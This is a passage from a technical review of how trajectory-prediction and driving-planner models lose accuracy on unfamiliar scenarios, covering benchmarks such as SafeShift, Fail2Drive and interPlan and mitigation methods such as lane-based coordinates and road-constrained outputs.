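*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on unfamiliar data, recommends using the same test examples to compare models that trained on that kind of data with models that didn't. One of its tasks is to find the heads of wheat plants in photographs, with training and test pictures from different countries. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. A model could therefore do worse on pictures from the test countries even if it had trained on pictures from those countries.

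The cleanest comparison is with a model trained only on the withheld kind, but there are rarely enough examples to train one. *WILDS* instead replaces part of the training data with examples of the withheld kind, keeping the total about the same. For wheat, this raised accuracy in the test countries from 49.6 to 63.3 percent, so unfamiliarity accounts for at least most of that difference. The mixed model may not be quite as accurate as one trained only on the withheld kind, because it has to fit both kinds of data.

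Navarro and colleagues could separate difficulty from unfamiliarity using models they have already trained. Their random-split models trained on about 70 percent of the scenes of every kind, including the kinds withheld in the other splits. Each special split withheld about 6,750 scenes, and roughly 1,000 of these should also be in the random split's test set, so neither the special-split model nor the random-split model trained on them. Both models could be scored on these scenes, although several runs of each would be needed to rule out luck.

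Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, show how to analyse a loss using only one model. They define a shared set of scenes that are common in both the training and the test data. If a kind of scene has a share $p$ of the training data and $q$ of the test data, its weight in the shared set is proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, which is zero if either share is zero.

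| Kind of scene | Share of training data | Share of test data | Share of shared set | Error in training domain | Error in test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 75% | 25% | 60% | 1 m | 1 m |
| Turn | 25% | 25% | 40% | 3 m | 4 m |
| Roundabout | 0% | 50% | 0% | – | 5 m |

The average error rises by 2.25 metres, from 1.5 metres in the training domain to 3.75 metres in the test domain. On the shared set, the average is 1.8 metres with the training domain's errors and 2.2 metres with the test domain's. The method therefore attributes 0.3 metres of the rise (1.8 − 1.5) to a larger share of hard but familiar scenes and 0.4 metres (2.2 − 1.8) to a change in behaviour, such as drivers turning differently in the new place. The remaining 1.55 metres (3.75 − 2.2) come from scenes that are rare or missing in training.

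That last part still mixes difficulty with unfamiliarity. Suppose a model trained on roundabouts had an error of 3 metres there instead of 5. Because roundabouts make up half of the test data, training on them would remove 1.0 of the 1.55 metres. The other 0.55 metres would remain because roundabouts are harder to predict.

### SafeShift and the recorded collisions

The safety split has a predecessor in *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023), which scored about 170,000 Waymo scenes and withheld the highest-scoring 20 percent. The score also covers accidents that a driver avoided early. Suppose a car at 10 metres per second is 30 metres from a crossing that a cyclist will reach in 3 seconds. The driver brakes early, so the recording looks harmless. *SafeShift* also computes what would have happened if the car had continued along its lane at constant speed, as with a distracted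 driver. The car and the cyclist would then have reached the crossing together. Each road user receives the higher of the recorded and what-if scores.

The table shows results for MTR and for the recorded human tracks. Here the collision rate is the average number of collisions per trajectory.

| Measure | Familiar scenes | Withheld scenes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, minADE | 0.72 m | 0.74 m | +3% |
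| MTR, minFDE | 1.59 m | 1.59 m | 0% |
| MTR, collision rate | 0.044 | 0.100 | +127% |
| Recorded tracks, collision rate | 0.005 | 0.017 | +240% |

MTR's collision rate more than doubled, but its forecasts were almost as accurate as before. The recorded tracks also collided more often, though these cannot all be real crashes. The test counts any overlap between two tracks as a collision, so small tracking errors can produce one when road users pass very close to each other. Road users are evidently closer together in the withheld scenes. A forecast that is 1.5 metres off may cause a collision with a cyclist 1 metre away, but not with a car 4 metres away. The higher collision rate is therefore mainly a sign that the scenes are difficult, and it gives little reason to think that MTR handled them worse for lack of training on them.

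*SafeShift* also includes a split based on clusters of road shapes and trajectories. On this split, MTR's minFDE rose from 1.50 to 1.55 metres, while its collision rate fell by 15 percent and that of the recorded tracks fell by 22 percent. In both splits, the predicted and recorded collision rates changed in the same direction.

The what-if calculation made only a modest difference, despite its prominence in the method. When the researchers chose the withheld scenes by the recorded motion alone, MTR's collision rate rose by 115 percent, compared with 127 percent when they used the full score, which includes that calculation.

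Stoler and colleagues then tried to reduce collisions by giving high-scoring road users more weight in training, adding the what-if score as an input and rewarding forecasts that avoid other road users. In the withheld scenes, MTR's collision rate fell from 0.100 to 0.086, but its minFDE rose from 1.59 to 1.91 metres. Collisions fell by a similar percentage in familiar scenes, so the changes made MTR's forecasts more cautious in general without narrowing the relative gap in collision rates between the two sets of scenes.

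### Withholding the most unusual decisions

Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov (2023), in *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios*, withheld unusual decisions instead of unusual scenes. In each case, a driver without right of way either accepts a gap by going ahead of an approaching vehicle or rejects it by waiting for the vehicle to pass. The data cover lane changes from highD, roundabout entries from rounD and left turns in a driving simulator. They split the data either at random or so that the test set contains the 20 percent most unintuitive decisions, such as accepting a very small gap or rejecting a very large one.

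The researchers compared two trajectory predictors, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, with four models that predict only whether the driver will accept the gap and go. They devised a strict measure for the last moment at which a forecast could still help the approaching vehicle brake safely. They set the alarm threshold low enough to catch every accepted gap, and the score is the share of rejected gaps that cause no false alarm. Suppose a model gives three accepted gaps probabilities of 12, 60 and 90 percent, and four rejected gaps 5, 8, 30 and 40 percent. The threshold has to be 12 percent, so only the rejected gaps at 5 and 8 percent cause no alarm, and the score is 50 percent.

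When the test set contained unusual decisions, no model did substantially better than random guessing on both datasets for which the researchers could calculate this score. They attribute the weaker results on this split to extrapolation beyond the training data, but the way the split selects cases also contributes. Suppose 100 drivers face the same 3-second gap and 20 of them accept it. If the split withholds those 20, the training data contain 80 rejections and no acceptances. The model learns that nobody accepts such a gap, and is then tested only on drivers who did. Even a model that correctly forecast a 20 percent chance of acceptance would score poorly on those cases. The training data include the same gap, but the split has changed how the situation relates to the outcome, which corresponds to the second part of Cai and colleagues' decomposition.

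*SafeShift* has a milder form of this problem because its score uses motion recorded after the forecast begins. *LongComp* avoids it by describing each scene using only data from the second before the forecast.

*Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, a follow-up study by Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), tested whether a theory of human decisions would help with such cases. Their Commotions model simulates a driver who perceives the other vehicle imprecisely, weighs delay against risk and changes course only once enough evidence has built up. On random splits of the rounD data, it had an average ADE of 1.08 metres, compared with 1.43 for Trajectron++ and 1.33 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. On the unusual decisions, it was significantly better than logistic regression in eight of eleven comparisons across datasets and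 measures, and never significantly worse.

However, the cognitive model was significantly worse than Trajectron++ in two of eleven comparisons on those decisions and better in none. Trajectron++ had the advantage of receiving two-dimensional positions, while the cognitive model received only distances along each vehicle's path. The same group later introduced a test framework in *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) and, using it, also found that leading trajectory predictors remain vulnerable when the test data differ from the training data.

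## Unseen scenarios when the model controls the vehicle

Nearly all the tests in the earlier sections score forecasts against a recording. The forecasts don't change the recording, so a model's mistakes don't affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves a simulated car, and the model's next input depends on where the car went.

Most models in such tests are planners, which choose the ego vehicle's path, not predictors of other road users' motion. Many planners learn by imitating a driver, which is much like forecasting the ego vehicle's motion, and they can learn shortcuts similar to those predictors learn. But a planner's failure is only indirect evidence of how well a trajectory predictor would forecast the motion of surrounding cars.

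### Why error in metres can mislead

A predictor with a smaller error can cause worse driving. Suppose a car is driving in the lane next to an automated vehicle. One predictor places the car 3 metres too far ahead in its own lane, which doesn't affect how the automated vehicle drives. Another places it 1.5 metres too far to the side, in the automated vehicle's path, so the planner brakes hard unnecessarily.

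*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight predictors of other road users' motion inside two planners in a traffic simulator, and scored the driving on safety, speed and smoothness. The predictors' average displacement error (ADE) on fixed recordings did not correlate significantly with driving performance for either planner, but ADE measured while the car was driving correlated strongly. Each predictor makes the automated car behave a little differently, and the surrounding traffic responds, so each predictor has to forecast different traffic.

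Computing time also affected the scores. When the simulation ran in real time, a predictor that assumed constant velocity and needed 1 millisecond scored 0.753 with the more sophisticated planner. LaneGCN, which needed 24 milliseconds, scored 0.637. When the predictors had thirty times as long to compute, they scored 0.761 and 0.742, respectively. All the learned predictors had trained on data from the same simulator, so this experiment did not include an unseen scenario.

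Displacement error is no better a guide to how well planners drive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven planners. The planner with the smallest error, 0.73 metres, had the second-worst driving score, while the one with the best driving score had an error of 0.92 metres. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the seven pairs in its table give −0.14. With only seven planners, neither value is distinguishable from zero. Scores from NAVSIM, an open-loop test that checks each planned path for collisions, road departures and progress, matched driving scores much more closely, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners.

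### How a small error becomes an unfamiliar situation

Even planners that score well on NAVSIM can fail when they control the vehicle. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 269 turns at junctions from three simulators that rebuild real recorded drives as realistic camera images. Four planners succeeded on 86 to 95 percent of turns in NAVSIM but only 9 to 68 percent in closed loop, even though the closed-loop rule for passing was more relaxed.

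One of the planners produced plans that strayed more than a metre from the human driver's path in 2 to 3 percent of frames inside a junction when the car was on that path, and in 12 percent when the car was where the planner's own driving had taken it. The researchers also rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry, which would take it 0.7 metres off course over the next 10 metres if uncorrected. The planners then failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had previously passed, depending on the planner, but only when the rotation was towards one side. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways made almost no difference.

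A turn at a junction is a familiar functional scenario, but the training data may not include a car pointing slightly the wrong way midway through the turn. A planner's failure rate in a new scenario is therefore hard to interpret without its failure rate in a familiar one.

### Paired routes in Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) compares standard and altered driving situations in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator with computer-generated towns. The test uses 100 pairs of short routes, 219 metres long on average. The routes in each pair share the same location, road and traffic settings. One contains a standard CARLA situation or an ordinary stretch of road, and the other adds a targeted change. The changes come from 17 new scenario classes, such as an animal crossing where CARLA would normally have a pedestrian.

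The driving score starts from the percentage of the route completed and multiplies it by a penalty for each infraction:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{RC}_i \prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

Here $\text{RC}_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ completed, and $p_{ij}$ is the factor for its $j$-th infraction, for example 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. The success rate is the percentage of routes completed without any infraction. If a model drives one route perfectly and completes another but hits a car, its driving score is (100 + 60) / 2 = 80 and its success rate is 50. The harmonic mean of the two is 2 × 80 × 50 / (80 + 50) = 61.5, which is closer to the lower value than the ordinary average of 65.

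The table gives the results for seven learned models and a rule-based driver, averaged over three test runs.

| Model | Success rate, familiar | Success rate, changed | Harmonic mean, familiar | Harmonic mean, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 30.3 | 27.5 |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 41.2 | 33.9 |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 72.4 | 61.5 |
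| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 80.8 | 67.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0% | 95.3% | 96.3 | 94.6 |

The success rate of the learned models fell by an average of 15 percentage points, or 22.8 percent in relative terms. Models that drove better on familiar routes generally lost more, partly because the weakest models' success rates were already low.

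The drop in performance depended strongly on what the change required the model to do. The last column below is the average change in harmonic mean for the four strongest models (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0).

| Type of change | Example | Correct response | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant object | Construction site in the opposite lane | Drive on | −4.4% |
| Unfamiliar reason to slow down | Animal crossing the road | Brake | −7.2% |
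| Unfamiliar obstacle | Car parked at an odd angle | Steer around it | −33.6% |
| Unfamiliar behaviour | Road completely blocked | Stop and wait | −53.6% |

In the training data, it was always possible to drive around an obstacle. When trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, the models often drove into them. When pedestrians were walking along the lane ahead, SimLingo hit them in 87 percent of cases, and its harmonic mean fell from 98.5 to 19.7. The model sometimes described a car or cyclist that was not there and tried to follow it. No model scored above zero when a wall printed with a picture of a road stood across the street.

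The pairing controls for location and traffic, but not always for difficulty. For the blocked road, the wall and the pedestrians in the lane, the familiar route is the same road with no special event. Part of the 53.6 percent may therefore come from stopping being harder than driving along a clear road, even for a model trained on both. The comparison is cleaner where an animal replaces a pedestrian or a parked car only changes its angle. Fail2Drive has no learned model trained on the new scenarios as a reference. Its 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, so the results for single classes are based on about six pairs each.

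### PlanT 2.0 and perfect perception

A camera-based model can fail because it misses an obstacle or because it detects the obstacle but plans badly. TransFuser++ failed in both ways in Fail2Drive. It missed some large objects that were plainly visible in its laser data, and in another scene it detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to continue at full speed.

PlanT 2.0 makes no perception errors, because the simulator gives it the true position, size and type of each object in its input. Its harmonic mean was the highest on familiar routes but fell the most on the changed routes, from 86.4 to 64.8. There it scored below TransFuser++, which relies on camera and laser data. Perfect perception is evidently not enough to prevent a large loss, though this result does not show how much of the camera-based models' loss comes from planning.

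In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) had already found some of the reasons by moving objects in the model's input. The model steered around a construction site in its lane, but it made the same manoeuvre when they moved the site into the opposite lane or beside the road. When they removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign, it drove straight at the sign. The model had learned to react to cones rather than to blocked space. In Fail2Drive, removing the cones reduced the model's harmonic mean from 100 to 0.

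Another shortcut involves the direction the model's own car is facing. The rule-based expert that PlanT 2.0 imitates passes an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, so in the training data that lane was always clear when the car had turned towards it. When the researchers rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees, the model abruptly planned to drive at normal speed, even with traffic coming towards it. As in the simulated car-following experiment, the network did not learn to separate two things that always occurred together in its training data.

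Some of these failures come from choices about the input. PlanT 2.0's training input included stationary objects only at construction sites, and pedestrians only if they were moving. The model receives a mailbox and a traffic cone as boxes of the same general type, so its swerve around a harmless mailbox is less surprising.

PlanT 2.0 also had an advantage because its main version had trained on Town13, the map that contains all the Fail2Drive routes. On CARLA's long validation routes in the same town, its normalised driving score was 28.6 with Town13 in the training data and 13.4 without it. Leaving out the town removed almost 40 percent of the original data, so the drop reflects both an unfamiliar place and less varied training. A model that had never trained in Town13 might do worse on both routes of a Fail2Drive pair.

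### Why the rule-based driver did well

The rule-based driver's harmonic mean fell only from 96.3 to 94.6, so nearly all the changed routes are drivable. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended this driver specifically for these scenarios, and it receives true object positions, so its score is not evidence that rules cope better with the unexpected.

Unadapted rule-based planners did much worse in interPlan, a test introduced in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024). The test adds construction sites, crashed cars, jaywalkers and parked vehicles to recorded nuPlan scenes, or changes the destination so that the car has to change lanes. Planners faced the resulting 80 scenarios without further training.

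nuPlan's closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100. As *Mosaic* (2026) describes it, a serious failure such as causing a collision sets the score for a scenario to zero, and otherwise the score combines progress, safety margins, speed and comfort. PDM-Closed, the best rule-based planner, fell from 92 on ordinary scenes to 42 on interPlan. Five learned planners fell from between 50 and 75 to between 4 and 25.

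PDM-Closed's score of 42 overstates its performance. It cannot change lanes, so it never reached the required lane in scenarios that required a lane change, but it still scored 62 in them for driving safely and smoothly in the wrong lane. This failure reflects a missing ability, unlike a network's failure on unfamiliar input. The two sets of scores also differ because interPlan adds a penalty for getting stuck behind an obstacle. The altered scenes include no correct trajectory to imitate, so Hallgarten and colleagues could not train a learned planner on them to find out how hard they are.

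Newer planners still score much lower in unseen scenarios. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports that Diffusion Planner scores 89.87 on ordinary nuPlan scenes with replayed traffic but 24.71 on interPlan, where *ExecDiffuser*'s own planner scores 38.35. Much higher scores are possible, since a hybrid of rules and a language-based planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026) reaches 74 on interPlan. These scores may not be strictly comparable, because *G2DP* (2026) describes interPlan as having 335 scenarios, not 80.

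### Recorded traffic in new cities

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested planners on unaltered scenes from new places. They converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 nuPlan scenarios, and used them to test planners trained on nuPlan's American and Singaporean data. The new scenes include car parks and pedestrian areas, and have far more pedestrians and cyclists than the training data.

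The scores of planners that imitate human drivers fell by up to 76 percent. The rule-based PDM-Closed also lost much of its score, mainly because it made less progress, but it had the fewest collisions. CaRL, which learned by trial and error in simulation, lost less than the imitation planners, plausibly because trial and error exposes a planner to its own mistakes, while imitation mostly shows it situations that a competent driver got into.

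The researchers loosened several scoring limits for the new cities, such as letting a car stray 3 metres outside the drivable area, instead of 0.3, before counting a violation. Stricter limits could only have made the loss larger. The researchers also replayed each recorded drive in the simulator and discarded scenes where the replay failed, so every remaining scene was possible to drive. None of the planners had trained in these cities, so the 76 percent figure combines the effect of unfamiliar places with that of crowded scenes that may be hard for any planner.

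### From an intersection to a motorway merge

Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026) changed the road type instead. In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control*, they trained controllers at an intersection without traffic lights and then, without further training, had them join a motorway from a slip road.

The study compared three designs. The first, model predictive control (MPC), involves no learning. Ten times a second, it calculates the steering and acceleration that would best follow a given path and speed over the next 16 steps, then carries out only the first step. It slows down if another car, assumed to keep its speed and heading, would soon cross its path. In the second design, a neural network trained by trial and error sets the speed that the MPC aims for. In the third, a network controls both steering and speed by itself.

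The table gives the percentage of 1,000 runs in which the car arrived safely.

| Scenario | Traffic at the start | MPC alone | MPC with learned speed | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 2 vehicles | 89.4% | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Intersection | 5 vehicles | 77.6% | 82.6% | 73.8% |
| Intersection | 10 vehicles | 62.8% | 67.3% | 53.3% |
| Merge | 1 vehicle | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Merge | 2 vehicles | 100% | 100% | 0% |
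| Merge | 4 vehicles | 87.8% | 83.3% | 0% |

At the merge, the network that controlled everything left the road within the first few steps of every run. The MPC stayed on the road because it follows a path supplied for that road. Using a network to set the speed improved results at the intersection in all traffic. At the merge, it made no difference in light and moderate traffic and worsened results in dense traffic.

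Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to adjust the vehicle's speed for cars coming from several directions, and that these adjustments made it harder for the MPC to find a gap in a single stream. For example, a car on the slip road may be level with a gap and moving at the same speed as the traffic. If the network slows it by 2 metres per second for three seconds, it drops back 6 metres and may end up beside the next car instead of the gap.

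They did not test this explanation. Another possible cause is that the speed network receives no lane map and gets vehicle positions in fixed coordinates. HATN also transferred poorly when it used fixed coordinates. In either case, the learned part was useful only on the road type it was trained on, and the part that received the new road's path directly did transfer.

### From simulators to roads

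None of these failure rates applies directly to real roads. CARLA uses a small set of objects and repeats the same events, which makes shortcuts such as reacting only to cones unusually easy to learn. Training data from real drives would include many more kinds of obstacle. The simulator in the merging study is even simpler, with idealised roads and other cars that do not try to avoid collisions.

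Results carry over poorly between simulators. Five of the seven planners that Gao and colleagues tested had a "home" simulator, on which their developers had trained them or reported results. These planners passed an average of 64 percent of turns on their home simulator, but only 36 percent on the other two. All three simulators reconstruct real drives, so performance fell even between fairly similar imitations of real roads. The simulators also cause some failures themselves. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 100 percent of the turns on one simulator, but only 88 and 89 percent on the others.

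Simulated traffic is another weak point. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that planners that did well on existing tests often failed when different software controlled the surrounding cars. If the tested car arrives early or late, a scripted event may also never occur as intended. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) tries to solve this by adjusting the other vehicles during the run. In CARLA, PlanT 2.0 sometimes braked for a parked car before it had pulled out, which made the car pull out later and left the model in a situation it had never trained on.

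Scenes rebuilt from a car's own sensors also have gaps. Canevaro and colleagues point out that a planner leaving the recorded path may drive into an area the recording car could not see. The simulator leaves that area empty even if someone was standing there, so the planner looks safer than it is.

Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. It is safe to say that it is not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary is doubtful for a model trained on real camera images, which could fail in CARLA merely because the graphics differ from real images. The claim is more convincing for a failure like PlanT 2.0's, where the input was correct and the model still drove into a blocked lane.

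## Methods that reduce the loss in unseen scenarios

In Rahmani and colleagues' merging experiment, the conventional controller stayed on an unfamiliar road because it received that road's path directly. Some trajectory predictors similarly build the shape of the road into their coordinates or output. Other methods change how the network trains, or switch to a simple rule when its forecast looks unreliable.

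### Coordinates that follow the lane

A Frenet frame describes a position by its distance $s$ along a reference line and its sideways distance $d$ from that line. In *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023) use the centreline of a lane as the reference line and convert each track to Frenet coordinates before the predictor receives it.

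Suppose one car follows a straight lane at 10 metres per second, and another drives at the same speed round a left-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres.

| Time | Straight lane, $(x, y)$ | Bend, $(x, y)$ | Either lane, $(s, d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (10, 0) | (9.9, 1.0) | (10, 0) |
| 2 s | (20, 0) | (19.5, 3.9) | (20, 0) |
| 3 s | (30, 0) | (28.2, 8.7) | (30, 0) |

Steady driving along a straight lane and steady driving around a bend trace the same path in lane coordinates. A network trained only on straight lanes can therefore forecast steady driving in the bend, and converting the forecast back to $x$ and $y$ puts it on the curve.

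The method must choose a reference lane using only the car's past track. For each lane, it computes the average distance between the track and the centreline, then shifts the centreline to pass through the car's current position and computes the distance again. The second distance mainly reflects how much their shapes differ. The method chooses the lane with the largest sum of the reciprocals of the two distances.

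This choice can fail at a junction, because the centrelines for going straight and turning right share the same approach. Suppose the method picks the straight centreline and the car turns right at 5 metres per second with a radius of 10 metres. After three seconds, the car is at (15, 0) in the turning lane's coordinates but at (10.0, −9.3) in the straight lane's coordinates, the same as in ordinary coordinates. The conversion has not removed the turn, so the network still has to predict it.

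When a car moves away from a lane, such as across a car park, its track is still measured against the nearest centreline, so any bend in that centreline distorts the track. Distortion also occurs on the road. A car that drives 10 metres round a bend, 3 metres inside a centreline with a radius of 15 metres, advances 12.5 metres along that centreline. Like the gap description of Hu and colleagues, the converted track leaves out how sharp the bend is.

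To test the method, Ye and colleagues described each scene in the original Argoverse dataset by 21 features, such as how much the lane changes direction. They compressed these to two numbers and grouped the scenes into ten clusters with K-means. Seven clusters supplied 143,202 training scenes and 35,800 validation scenes, and the other three supplied 66,412 test scenes. The table gives the minFDE over three seconds.

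| Predictor | Familiar clusters, ordinary coordinates | Withheld clusters, ordinary coordinates | Familiar clusters, lane coordinates | Withheld clusters, lane coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1.39 m | 3.75 m | 1.72 m | 2.02 m |
| Simple recurrent network | 4.42 m | 4.73 m | 4.43 m | 4.45 m |
| WIMP | 1.12 m | 1.25 m | 1.13 m | 1.15 m |
| LaneGCN | 1.10 m | 1.16 m | 1.10 m | 1.12 m |
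| HiVT | 1.21 m | 1.38 m | 1.24 m | 1.26 m |

For HiVT, the gap in error between familiar and withheld clusters shrank from 14.5 to 1.9 percent, partly because error on the familiar clusters rose slightly. Error on the withheld clusters also fell, by 9 percent for HiVT, 8 percent for WIMP and 3 percent for LaneGCN. Differences in scene difficulty cannot explain these gains, since both versions of each predictor were tested on the same scenes.

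It is less clear how unfamiliar the withheld scenes were. Scenes near the border of a cluster may have close neighbours in the training data, as in *LongComp*. Ye and colleagues point out that the clusters do not overlap, but this is true of all K-means clusters. Because the features describe the road, however, this split is closer to withholding a road layout than most tests on another dataset are.

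### Forecasts confined to the road

Lane coordinates make unfamiliar roads look familiar but do not stop a network from forecasting a path off the road. Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, restrict the output itself. Their algorithm searches the lane map for every direction the car may take and finds the left and right edges of the drivable lanes in each. It then places matching points along the two edges, one metre apart. For each pair, the network predicts only a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

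$$p = w\,p_{\text{left}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{right}}$$

If the edges are at (10, 2) and (10, −2), a weight of 0.75 puts the path at (10, 1). No permitted weight puts it beyond either edge. The network also predicts the acceleration, limited to 8 metres per second squared. A steering formula with a maximum curvature then turns the path and acceleration into a trajectory. Because the edges can enclose several lanes, the car can change lanes, which is harder to represent with a single reference line.

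Abouelazm and colleagues added this restricted output to HPTR, a transformer-based predictor, and trained it on Argoverse 2. They applied Bahari and colleagues' artificial bends to 100 scenes. The original HPTR made off-road forecasts in 66 percent of cases and the restricted version in 1 percent. The restriction nearly guarantees this result, and forecasts from Bahari's lane-following rule also stayed on the road. A forecast that stays on the road can still have the wrong speed or take the wrong exit, and the off-road rate does not measure these errors.

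U-turns are a more demanding test because, according to the paper, they occur in the validation data but not in the training data. On left U-turns, minFDE fell from 20.19 to 3.84 metres. This is one of the few reported gains on a manoeuvre missing from training, but it probably rests on very few scenes. Argoverse 2 has eight times as many training scenes as validation scenes, so if scenes were split randomly between the two sets, even two U-turns would both land in validation only about once in 80 times. In every case, the best forecast still ended more than 2 metres from the true endpoint.

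Over the whole validation set, the restriction raised minFDE from 1.71 to 1.82 metres. Part of this increase comes from noise in the recordings. Even a path that follows the true track as closely as the physical limits allow ends an average of 0.59 metres from the true endpoint, because about 10 percent of the recorded steps break those limits. The method also needs a correct map, and it cannot represent a car that pulls into an unmapped driveway.

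### Equations of motion

Zong and colleagues' physics-guided causal model uses a different regularity, the way a car moves when its wheels turn. With speed $v$, heading $\theta$, steering angle $\delta$, wheelbase $L$ and acceleration $a$, the equations are

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta,\quad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta,\quad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v\tan\delta}{L},\quad \dot{v} = a$$

The rules of vehicle motion hold in every city. For example, a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres always needs a steering angle of about 3.2 degrees to drive round a bend with a 50-metre radius.

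A small network in the model estimates $\dot{\theta}$ and $\dot{v}$ directly, without a steering limit. Further layers combine the resulting path with the scene to produce the final positions, which need not obey the equations. The physics gives the network a plausible starting point but, unlike Abouelazm's formula, does not restrict its output.

When the model was trained on nuPlan and tested on nuScenes, its minFDE was 3.91 metres with neither the equations nor the split map description. It was 2.65 metres with the equations alone, 2.53 metres with the split description alone and 2.01 metres with both. Each part evidently helps, but the version with neither did much worse than Wayformer, an ordinary predictor, which had an error of 2.62 metres. Some of the improvement therefore only makes up for a weak starting design.

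In the transfer from Waymo to nuPlan, Zong and colleagues report that their method beat the best competitor by 0.025 metres in minADE and 0.083 metres in minFDE on six-second forecasts.

### Switching between a network and a rule

A constant-velocity forecast cannot follow a bend, but it does not depend on training data. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines this kind of forecast with MTR and trains a router to choose between them. The router learns to give a higher score to whichever forecast better matches the true trajectory. It learns from MTR's forecasts at every stage of training, including the poor early ones, so that it can recognise bad forecasts later.

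The table gives minFDE on vehicles, with no training on the test dataset except in the last column.

| Training and test data | MTR | Constant velocity | Router's choice | MTR trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to Argoverse | 12.88 m | 8.04 m | 7.14 m | 0.84 m |
| Argoverse to Waymo | 9.79 m | 16.64 m | 8.38 m | 1.53 m |

The router did better than either forecast alone in both directions, but its error was still more than five times that of a locally trained MTR. It can only choose between two forecasts, so it cannot help when both are bad. On familiar data, it made the results slightly worse.

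MTR's errors in Li and colleagues' test are surprisingly large. In Feng and colleagues' common format, an MTR trained on Waymo had a Brier-FDE of only 3.63 on Argoverse 2. The versions of Argoverse and the test settings differ, but a gap this wide suggests that mismatched inputs, as well as unfamiliar traffic, may have impaired MTR. A fallback rule can help most when the network fails that badly.

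Zong and colleagues tested the ensemble and plain MTR using a common format, and the ensemble did far worse. After training on nuPlan, its minFDE on nuScenes was 9.21 metres, compared with 3.24 for MTR. After training on Waymo and testing on nuPlan, the figures were 8.37 and 2.13 metres. They suggest that the router selected poorly in unfamiliar scenes and that the constant-velocity rule failed on turns.

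The scoring may exaggerate the difference. The ensemble's Brier-FDE exactly equals its minFDE, which is possible only if the scored forecast has a weight of 1. The paper therefore appears to compare a single forecast from the ensemble with the best of six from MTR. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect a benefit when the learned predictor already transfers reasonably well.

### Pretraining on hidden parts of a scene

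*Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning And Adaptive Prompting* (Messaoud, Cord and Alahi, 2025) changes the training rather than the coordinates or the output. Before the network learns to forecast, it learns to reconstruct scenes in which 90 percent of the past positions, 97 percent of the future positions and 75 percent of the map points are hidden. With 2 seconds of history and 6 seconds of future, about two positions remain from each part of a track, so the network has to use the lanes and the other vehicles to reconstruct the rest.

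A second copy of the network, the teacher, receives the complete scene, including the future, and sorts scenes into groups. The first copy is trained to assign the incomplete scene to the same group, which encourages it to represent the scene as a whole as well as its details. Messaoud and colleagues then freeze most of the network and train only the output layer and a small set of extra inputs, called prompts, for each group of scenes.

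The table shows Brier-FDE on nuScenes.

| Training data | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3.12 | 2.75 |
| nuScenes | 3.06 | 2.62 |

Pretraining reduced the transferred model's error by 12 percent, but it helped the model trained on nuScenes slightly more, so the gap between them grew from 2 to 5 percent.

Pretraining on scenes with parts hidden does not always improve transfer much. Forecast-MAE, an earlier predictor with similar pretraining, improved only from 3.30 to 3.28 in the same transfer. One difference is that Messaoud's network is trained to forecast several trajectories during pretraining and keeps the layers that produce them.

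### Self-training in a new city

Recordings from a new place can help even without the true trajectories. *STraj* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a predictor in one city and uses it to forecast trajectories in another. It then continues training the predictor on some of these forecasts, treated as true trajectories, together with the real ones from the first city.

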